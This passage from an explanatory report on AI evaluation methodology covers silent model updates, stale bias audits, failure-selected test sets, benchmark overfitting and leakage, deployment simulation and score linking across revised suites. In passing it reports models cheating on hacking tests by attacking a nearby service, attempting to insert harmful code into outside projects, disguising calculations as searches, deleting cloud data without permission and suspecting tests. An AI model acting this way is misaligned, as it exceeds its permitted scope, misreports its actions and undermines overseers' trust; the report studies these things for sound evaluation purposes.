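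Outsiders would have less to infer if providers announced their changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine companies on how well the public can follow changes to their models after release. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest with 8 points and OpenAI highest with 23.

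| What the public can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of names that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias uses | 2 of 9 |
| A way to link a served answer to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

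The nine companies' changelogs cover launches and prices better than changes in behaviour. Only three or four of the companies document how an existing version's behaviour has changed (the paper gives both numbers). DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking but doesn't identify the snapshot that was tested. A developer who requests the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 therefore can't tell whether the results apply to it. Anthropic comes closest to linking its evaluations to the model it serves, because it names fixed versions and says that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, and customers still have to trust Anthropic about which model its servers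 run.

The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents, so any alteration produces a different code. An evaluator can record the hash and request the same version later, but must still trust Replicate to run the version requested.

Outside testers also face a legal obstacle. Six of the nine companies have terms that either restrict benchmarking or discourage it by broadly banning some competitive uses. Cohere, which came second on the scorecard, explicitly prohibits benchmarking.

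One person assigned all the scores. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. This uncertainty affects the totals more than simple findings such as the absence of a public list. The scorecard also measures disclosure, so it doesn't show how often a company changes its models, with or without notice.

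Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to act when a change crosses a set threshold. A large shift in capability would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a safety filter would require a public log entry. They acknowledge that a provider could keep its model stable on the official test prompts while its behaviour drifts on other prompts.

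### When an audit goes out of date

If a served model changes, earlier test results may no longer describe it. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines whether an audit stays accurate for that long.

Facchini had language models act as venture capital investors. Each model read a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's name and university to signal gender, origin and an elite or ordinary education. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, only the GPT-4.1 snapshot of 14 April 2025 was still available in the same way, and Facchini sent it the same 5,400 requests again, word for word.

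The two audits measured nine effects, such as the extra money for founders from elite universities. A joint test showed that the set of effects had changed (p = 0.005). The elite bonus fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and a bonus for founders with French names disappeared. Both changes are significant if every request counts as independent. But the requests used only 36 names, and when Facchini treated the names as the independent units and corrected for nine tests, no single change was significant. The earlier audit was therefore probably out of date, but these results can't identify with confidence which findings had changed.

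The cause is also unknown. Facchini did not record which version answered in 2025, so we know the model's name only from the code that sent the requests. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a fixed model's output, which would be enough to explain the result. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change on any of the 19 OpenAI services they monitored, but their monitoring ended in 2025, before most of the year covered by Facchini's study.

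Founders from elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs of the audit, across five providers, but the form of that advantage could change when a provider replaced a model. DeepSeek's older model mainly gave these founders more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often. The gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among the founders who received funding, the gap in amounts shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported an improvement.

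Facchini also read the providers' policies and contracts. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to it. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral had promised six months and given three. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, but an employer who relied on an audit of the old model and kept using its name would have seen nothing unusual in the replies.

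Facchini recommends that providers state the version used in every response, and that a change of model, rather than a fixed date, should trigger a new audit. Facchini developed the theory behind this advice after seeing the first two rounds of data, and the study covers only one kind of decision. A year between audits may therefore be too long in some cases and needlessly short in others. Until providers report changes reliably, an employer could use a change detector as the trigger. The monitoring would cost a few dollars a year, but every harmless change it flagged could mean paying for another audit.

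## Do tests built from past failures give a true picture of a model?

A developer can also mistake an unchanged model for a better one. A regression suite made from complaints is a failure-selected test set, meaning it consists of cases an earlier model got wrong. When the developer reruns the set, the score usually rises even if the model is the same.

### An improvement without a change

Suppose the online shop runs its assistant once on 1,000 prompts. The assistant has a 95% chance of passing each of 900 prompts and a 30% chance of passing each of the other 100, but the shop doesn't know which are which. The shop saves the prompts the assistant failed and reruns the same assistant on only those.

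| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of passing | 95% | 30% | 88.5% on average |
| Failures on the first run | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| Of those, passes on the rerun | 43 | 21 | 64 |

The score on the saved prompts has risen from 0% to about 55%. The shop chose these prompts because the assistant had failed them all on an earlier run, so the 0% didn't measure its ability. The easy prompts had failed by bad luck, and even the hard ones pass sometimes. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean, and "regression" here doesn't mean a fault.

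The effect also works in reverse. If the shop had instead saved the 885 prompts that passed, the same assistant would pass only about 93% of them on the rerun, which would look like a seven-point decline.

Suppose an update raises the pass rate on hard prompts from 30% to 60% and doesn't change the rate on easy ones. The new version passes about 74% of the saved failures. That is a gain of 74 points over the original 0%, but 18 points over a fresh run of the old version. Across all 1,000 prompts, the pass rate rises by three points. The shop needs the fresh run to learn how much the update helped with the saved failures, and the full set to learn how much it helped customers.

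Saving only prompts that the assistant fails three times in a row would remove nearly all the easy ones, but the unchanged assistant would still pass 30% of the remaining prompts.

### Comparing rivals on one model's mistakes

A fresh run gives the old version a fair baseline, but the saved failures are still not a fair test for comparing it with another company's model. Suppose the shop is considering a rival that also passes 88.5% of the 1,000 prompts. If the rival's failures are unrelated to the current assistant's, it will pass about 88.5% of the saved failures, while the current assistant passes 55%. The rival leads by about 33 points, although either would serve customers equally well. If the same prompts are hard for both models, they tie. Most real pairs probably fall between these two cases, and the scores don't show where.

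OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its results for GPT-6 Astra. It tested the model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less often than Astra, and they did. Astra may well be more robust, since it also did better against attackers that changed tactics during a conversation. But if the fixed prompts exploit weaknesses specific to the older models, the gap on those prompts exaggerates the difference in robustness.

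The bias test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has a similar weakness. It uses more than 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini, and checks whether answers differ in harmful ways between users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI made the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides each model's score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. This is reasonable if the prompts are ten times as hard as ordinary ones for every model. But they might be no harder for a newer model, and dividing by ten would then understate its bias tenfold.

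The shop can compare the two models fairly by running both on all 1,000 prompts. For a harder test, it can collect failures from both models in the same way, then run both again on those prompts.

### Passing the case without fixing the fault

An engineer could stop the late-refund failures by telling the assistant that losing a job or a relative doesn't change the deadline. The assistant would then pass the saved cases, but it might still promise a refund to someone going through a divorce.

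Training on cases close to the test creates the same risk. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking's resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The test cases came from the same data as the training cases, and OpenAI warned that the results do not show how the model would handle new attacks. In GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak test, half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data, which is a better check on whether the training generalises.

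A model can score perfectly on a test modelled on one incident but not on a related test. Earlier OpenAI models had misbehaved in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face while attempting difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI then built a test in which a model could cheat on such problems by attacking a nearby service outside its task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI says it had not created training tasks aimed at this test.

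The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in a different simulated hacking challenge, in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into outside open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the challenge might be simulated, so the institute could not say whether it would do the same on a real network. Even so, the zero on OpenAI's test is not evidence that Astra stays within its task in general.

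### Tuning against the same test

A team overfits a test when it raises the score in ways that don't carry over to new cases, and it can do this by accident. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. If a team tries ten equally good sets of instructions on a test with a standard error of two points, the highest score will be about three points too high by luck, and the team will choose the instructions that got it.

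The danger grows when each attempt depends on earlier scores. If a team chooses all its candidates before seeing any results, a standard error bound implies that going from 10 candidates to 1,000 requires about 77% more test items for the same accuracy. If the team designs each candidate in response to the last score, the number of items needed grows, in the worst case, with the square root of the number of candidates, so the same increase would require ten times as many items.

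Repeated scores on the same test can leak information about its answers. Suppose an attacker submits random guesses for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About half of the submissions score slightly above 50%. The attacker keeps those, reverses every answer in the others, and takes a majority vote on each question. After 400 submissions, the vote scores about 69% on this test, but it would do no better than guessing on new questions.

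Ordinary research seems to do much less damage. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original methods to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old tests, the later gains should have shrunk on new pictures. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. A later study of more than 100 competitions on the data-science site Kaggle also found little severe overfitting.

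One explanation, from Blum and Hardt in 2015, is that researchers usually respond only to clear improvements on the best result so far. They proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when it beats the record by a sufficient margin, so most attempts reveal almost nothing about the test.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested another explanation, that good methods are simple enough to describe briefly. They had AI agents based on Claude develop machine-learning models for eight tasks. One agent looked for a good method using its scores on a validation set, which is data reserved for comparing attempts. A second agent, which never saw that set, largely matched the result using a summary of at most 32 tokens, which is too short to carry many of the validation set's quirks.

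The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. The false gains disappeared when a second agent worked from only a short summary. By the same reasoning, the shop should trust a one-line fix, such as having the assistant check the order date before discussing money, more than a page of exceptions, one for each complaint.

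A language model's training data may contain the test, a problem that did not arise in the picture studies. In an extreme example from *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 92.86 on a translation test after training on the public test sets, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 26.20. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some recent base models reproduce whole test questions and answers that were not in their prompts. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking across 20 benchmarks. Scores can also rise without a leak, through what *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls "biased overtraining", in which a developer trains heavily on the kinds of task it expects in the test.

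The shop's test suite is private, so a leak is less likely, but the shop could cause one itself by using the same complaints for both training and testing.

Results about tests that report a single score may also be too reassuring for tests that report several. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain that the Ladder works because few attempts set a new record. If a test measures accuracy, safety and cost separately, many more attempts can be the best in some respect, and each one reveals something about the test items. They prove that the square-root requirement returns even when the number of criteria grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

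They also attacked saved results from four public language-model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for dividing questions between two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. In one condition, it received a submission's score on each task only if no earlier submission had done at least as well on every task. In 95% of those trials, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the program received only overall scores that set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials.

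The program made between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions per benchmark, far more than a product team would, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their result still shows a drawback of setting separate pass marks for privacy, refunds and tone. Separate marks help a release gate catch a serious fault, but each run also gives engineers more information about the test cases.

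*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) examines whether a comparison of models is still fair when all of them were tuned on the same test. According to the paper, no earlier study had isolated this effect, though one had shown that a single deliberately tuned model could reach the top ranks of a drug-chemistry leaderboard.

### The failures nobody sent in

A test suite built from complaints also overrepresents the kinds of failure that users are more likely to report. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, wrong return deadlines accounted for 500 failures and two complaints, while cut-off replies accounted for 50 failures and ten complaints. If the shop writes one test per complaint, ten of its 12 tests will cover cut-off replies, even though wrong deadlines were ten times as common.

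| Change to the assistant | Tests passed | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fix only the cut-off replies | 10 of 12 (83%) | 50 of 550 (9%) |
| Fix only the wrong deadlines | 2 of 12 (17%) | 500 of 550 (91%) |

The version with the much lower score is far better for customers. Cleaning up the saved cases can't correct this mismatch, since users don't report most failures. The shop also needs a representative set, which is a random sample of real conversations, whether or not anyone complained about them.

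### The two kinds of set in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's system cards show why a developer might want both kinds of test. By August 2025, its models scored so close to perfect on its standard test of requests for forbidden content that the test no longer showed small changes in safety. OpenAI had therefore created a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, introduced with ChatGPT agent. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI told readers to expect lower scores on this set.

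In the March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that it built these tests "around cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses", and that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The GPT-6 Astra card repeats the warning in September. It adds that OpenAI expects error rates to be much higher than in normal use on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors.

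The GPT-5.4 card also included a trial of representative prompts. OpenAI used it to estimate that about 47 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break its harassment policy, before counting the effect of other safeguards. Williams and colleagues later published live rates, which can be compared directly with the forecasts. The table covers six of the nine kinds of forbidden content for which they had both a forecast and a live rate, and it uses revised forecasts made after the card.

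| Forbidden content | Challenging prompts failed, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Live failures per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 from representative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 56.0 → 63.4 | 36.5 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 | 92.1 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 | 15.9 |
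| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.4 failed about one in five of the challenging harassment prompts, but only about one in 1,600 live replies contained harassment. The challenging set also makes harassment look three times as common as sexual content, when sexual content was more common in live use.

A perfect score also does not mean that a problem has gone. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, yet the live rate had fallen only slightly. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so that test could not detect that the live rate had risen more than fivefold, though the behaviour was still very rare.

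### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI calls its method for producing such forecasts Deployment Simulation. The new model rewrites the last reply in recent conversations, and graders count the misbehaviour. The researchers choose the conversations at random so the results represent ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and deceiving users about tools. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered a revised set on 20 April. They did not look at the live results until the next day, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to the outcomes, although the revised set was not strictly a pre-release prediction.

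The simulation got the direction of large changes in forbidden content right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

Those percentages come from only 13 cases, and nine of them concern GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the team simulated after the live results existed. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were ties on extremism, where no model had failed anything. Without those three cases, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the challenging prompts score seven out of ten. The simulation is probably better, but the evidence is weaker than "92% against 54%" suggests.

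Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Williams and colleagues used earlier models' results to convert scores on challenging prompts into expected live rates, then compared these forecasts with the simulation's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rates in six of nine categories. It had been closer in eight, but after seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error that had made the forecasts from challenging prompts look worse. They no longer treat the result as confirmation, even though its p-value is just under 0.05.

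An even simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, did about as well as the simulation overall. The simulation beat it in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat it in eight. But looking only at those categories is also a form of selection, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

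The method's clearest advantage is that it can find faults nobody has written a test for. GPT-5.1 had introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model did sums in the browser and presented them as searches. The researchers later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so an audit before the real release could have given OpenAI advance warning. This is a single, fairly common fault, found in hindsight, but a test suite built from complaints could not have included it until somebody noticed it in use.

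The habit was hard to forecast even once it was known. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 live replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service. Williams and colleagues removed that source of error by comparing two simulations of GPT-5.4, one using old conversations and the other using GPT-5.4's own conversations. The results then differed by at most a factor of about 2.5.

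Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of cases from each of six groups of traditional evaluations. In this respect, simulation has a large advantage over invented scenarios, but a smaller one over failures saved from real use.

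### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried 100,000 from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

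Predictions from public chat data are useful for broad comparisons but too imprecise for close ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

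Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge how 15 models from four companies replied to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking almost matched that of Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Both rankings may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly, so Sheahan and Carroll don't take the match as proof that old, mostly mundane chats reveal dangerous behaviour.

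### What old conversations cannot show

Users adapt to a new model. They give it longer tasks if it can handle them, and those conversations don't exist yet when the team runs the simulation. The simulation also stops after one reply, though the researchers say simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

New features cause a similar gap. If the shop starts letting its assistant change delivery addresses, last month's conversations won't show whether it sends parcels to the wrong person. OpenAI's main study also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API.

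For a typical category, the live rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI changing the model's instructions. A forecast therefore depends on which weeks its conversations come from, and Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations.

Tools are harder to replay than text. An agent may read files, run commands and send messages, and the files have usually changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool replies and read-only access to some services. A judge then had to pick the real session from a pair, one real and one simulated.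 If it could not tell them apart, it would be expected to pick the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% before these additions.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation was less convincing this time, as the judge mistook it for the real session in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning raised the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The gap in misbehaviour between the models remained when OpenAI left out tasks where either had done so. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so replaying real work may become a less reliable way to hide a test as models improve.

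Finally, a random sample contains few rare events. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A severe failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million simulated ones, so OpenAI still uses adversarial tests to look for such failures.

### Choosing a set for the question

| Question | Suitable test |
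|---|---|
| Has a known fault come back? | Saved failures, run on both the old and new versions |
| Does the fix cover similar cases? | New variants that the engineers have not seen |
| Which of two models copes better with hard cases? | Hard cases chosen without favouring either model |
| How often will users encounter a fault? | A random sample of recent conversations |
| Could a rare but severe failure occur? | Attacks and stress tests aimed at that failure |

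A team can sometimes answer two of these questions with one test if it controls how it selects the cases. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for their extra share of the sample. Suppose late refund requests make up 1% of the shop's traffic. The shop tests 500 random late requests and 500 random others, and the assistant fails 20% of the first group and 2% of the second. The plain average is 11%, but weighting each group by its share of real traffic gives an estimate of 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.2%.

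The shop now has a reasonably precise failure rate for late refunds and a fair estimate of the rate across all its customers. It could not make this correction with a suite built from complaints, because it doesn't know how likely each failure was to lead to a complaint.

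## Can scores be compared after the test set changes?

The online shop has to compare scores from different dates to track its assistant over several years. But its test set will change as staff add new complaints and remove items that are no longer useful.

Suppose the old model passes 80 of 100 items. The shop removes 20 items that the old model always passes and adds 40 from new complaints. The shop then runs both the old model and its replacement on the revised set.

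| Items | Old model passes | New model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kept items | 60 (75%) | 68 (85%) |
| 40 new items | 10 (25%) | 22 (55%) |
| Revised set of 120 | 70 (58%) | 90 (75%) |

If the shop publishes only the current model's score on the current set, the published score falls from 80% to 75%, even though the new model does better than the old one on both the kept items and the added ones. Revising the set lowers the old model's score by 22 points, to 58%, and the new model scores 17 points higher than that on the revised set.

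Revising the test set can also hide a decline. If the shop had only removed the 20 items that the old model failed, a new model that failed four of the remaining 80 would have scored 95%.

### Rescoring, anchor items and overlap

The most direct remedy is to rescore the old model on the revised set, where it scores 58% and the new model scores 75%. To do this, the shop must still be able to run the old model, with the same harness and grader as the new one. The 17-point gain also applies only to this set, which favours the new model because a third of its items come from complaints about the old one.

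If the old model is no longer available, the shop can still compare the two models on the 80 kept items, as long as it saved the old model's result for each item and not just the total. These are anchor items, which testers leave unchanged to link scores from two versions of a test. The new model scores ten points higher on them. But the shop has to assume that the anchors are as difficult as before and still represent the work. They also can't measure a skill that only the new complaints involve.

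If the shop dropped items because the old model had passed them once, the model's saved score on the kept items would be slightly too low because of regression to the mean. The example avoids this because the old model always passes the dropped items.

The shop can also report scores on both sets for a period. If the new model passes all 20 dropped items, the shop would report a rise from 80% to 88% on the original set and from 58% to 75% on the revised one. The sets share the 80 kept items, so running both takes 140 items instead of 120. But a short period may include too few models to show whether the two sets rank them in the same order.

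The gains of 8, 10 and 17 points are all correct. They differ because each describes a different set of items.

### Chain-linking

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they measure inflation, because people stop buying some goods and start buying others. They use a method called chain-linking. In the month when they change the basket of goods, they price both the old and new baskets. They then measure the price change within each basket and multiply the results. If the old basket rose by 3% before the switch and the new one by 2% after it, prices rose by about 5.1% overall (1.03 × 1.02 ≈ 1.051).

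The shop's old model provides the overlap because it has a score on both sets. But the shop must choose which quantity to link, such as pass rates, failure rates or odds (passes divided by failures).

| Quantity | Old model, original ÷ revised set | New model, revised set | New model, linked to original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 80% ÷ 58.3% = 1.37 | 75% | 103% |
| Failure rate | 20% ÷ 41.7% = 0.48 | 25% | 12% failures, or 88% passes |
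| Odds | 4 ÷ 1.4 = 2.86 | 3 | 8.57, or 90% passes |

Linking pass rates works badly here because pass rates, unlike prices, can't rise above 100%. Linking failure rates assumes that the new model reduces failures by the same proportion on both sets. In this example, it has 40% fewer failures than the old model on both the kept items (12 instead of 20) and the new ones (18 instead of 30), but the reductions rarely match this closely in real results.

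Errors also build up along the chain. If each link has an independent standard error of three points, the standard error after nine revisions is 3 × √9 = 9 points.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of passing depends only on ability θ minus difficulty b:

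P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance of passing is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. Rearranging the formula gives θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the pass rate.

To keep the calculation short, suppose all the kept items are equally difficult and set their difficulty to 0. The old model passes 75% of them, so its ability is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. The new model passes 85%, so its ability is 1.73. The old model passes only 25% of the new items, so their difficulty must be 1.10 above its ability, or 2.20. The new model should therefore pass about 39% of the new items:

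1 / (1 + e^(2.20 − 1.73)) ≈ 0.39

That is 15 or 16 of the 40, but the new model passes 22. With so few items, chance could explain the gap, which is only about one standard error if all the results are independent. The new complaints may also involve a skill in which the new model has improved more, such as resisting an upset customer. The Rasch model can't represent that, because it gives each model a single ability and each item the same difficulty for every model.

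If those assumptions are close enough to the truth, models can be compared without taking the same test. A future model that takes only the new items and passes 30 of the 40 would have an ability of 2.20 + 1.10 = 3.30, on the same scale as the old model.

### When the anchors stop working

Suppose now that the new model is no better than the old one, but engineers have written a separate instruction for each of eight anchor items that the old model failed. The new model passes 68 of the 80 anchors, as before, but only 10 of the 40 new items. Suppose also that the provider retired the old model before anyone could run it on the new items.

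The calculation gives the new model an ability of 1.73, although its true ability is 1.10. Because the model passes only a quarter of the new items, their difficulty is estimated as 1.73 + 1.10 = 2.83 instead of 2.20. Every later model tested on the new items will get an ability estimate about 0.6 too high, even if it has never seen the anchors.

Anchors that leak into a model's training data cause the same error, because the model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out. A regression suite is therefore a poor source of anchors, since engineers study its failures to fix them. The shop needs anchors that are hidden from everyone who adjusts the assistant.

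The shop can also check the anchors against each other. If the new model improves on the eight items that engineers worked on but on none of the other 72, the shop should leave those eight out of the link. This check fails once most anchors have leaked, because a leak then looks like general improvement.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress using the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on each task, then fits a curve relating an agent's success to the time people took. The curve resembles the Rasch model, with human time in place of difficulty. METR can therefore add a task without anchors, provided it knows how long people take and human time is a good guide to how hard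 tasks are for AI.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January 2026 revision that enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, agents could cheat or the scoring was wrong. It then rescored 14 of the 33 models it had measured and published the old and new results together. It did not rescore the others because some were no longer available, some needed different software, and some had never been close to the best models of their time.

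| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Revised suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew 16-fold on the original suite and 59-fold on the revised one. Without rescoring, comparing GPT-5's new result with GPT-4's old one would have shown a 25-fold increase, which matches the growth on neither suite.

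The revision also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 131 days on the revised suite, compared with 165 on the original. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Measured since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. However, the two trends share their earliest points, because METR had to reuse the original results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

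METR had also changed its harness, so it ran five models on the original tasks in both the old and new harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old harness, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR concluded that the harness explained only a small share of the changes. This also means subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score wouldn't have corrected for the new harness.

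Changing the analysis can shift a series of scores even if the tasks stay the same. Correcting a statistical mistake in March 2026 lowered METR's time horizons by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. METR's results page records the correction in a dated log and still offers the original series next to the current one.

Outside reanalyses suggest that METR's trend is more reliable than its individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR's revision of the tasks had changed the post-2023 doubling time by about 21%, so the choice of tasks may affect the trend more than errors in the human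 times do.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to test whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This may also help explain why GPT-4's results changed so much in the revision. Where difficulty barely changes with task length, a small change in the success rate can change the estimated time horizon a lot.

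METR described the revised suite as already nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published another update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

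Longer tasks extend the range the measure can cover, but timing people on them is expensive. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. The top of the scale therefore depends heavily on experts' guesses about how long the work would take.

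### Epoch AI's index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can keep comparing models after they reach the top of any single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale, using a method similar to item response theory.

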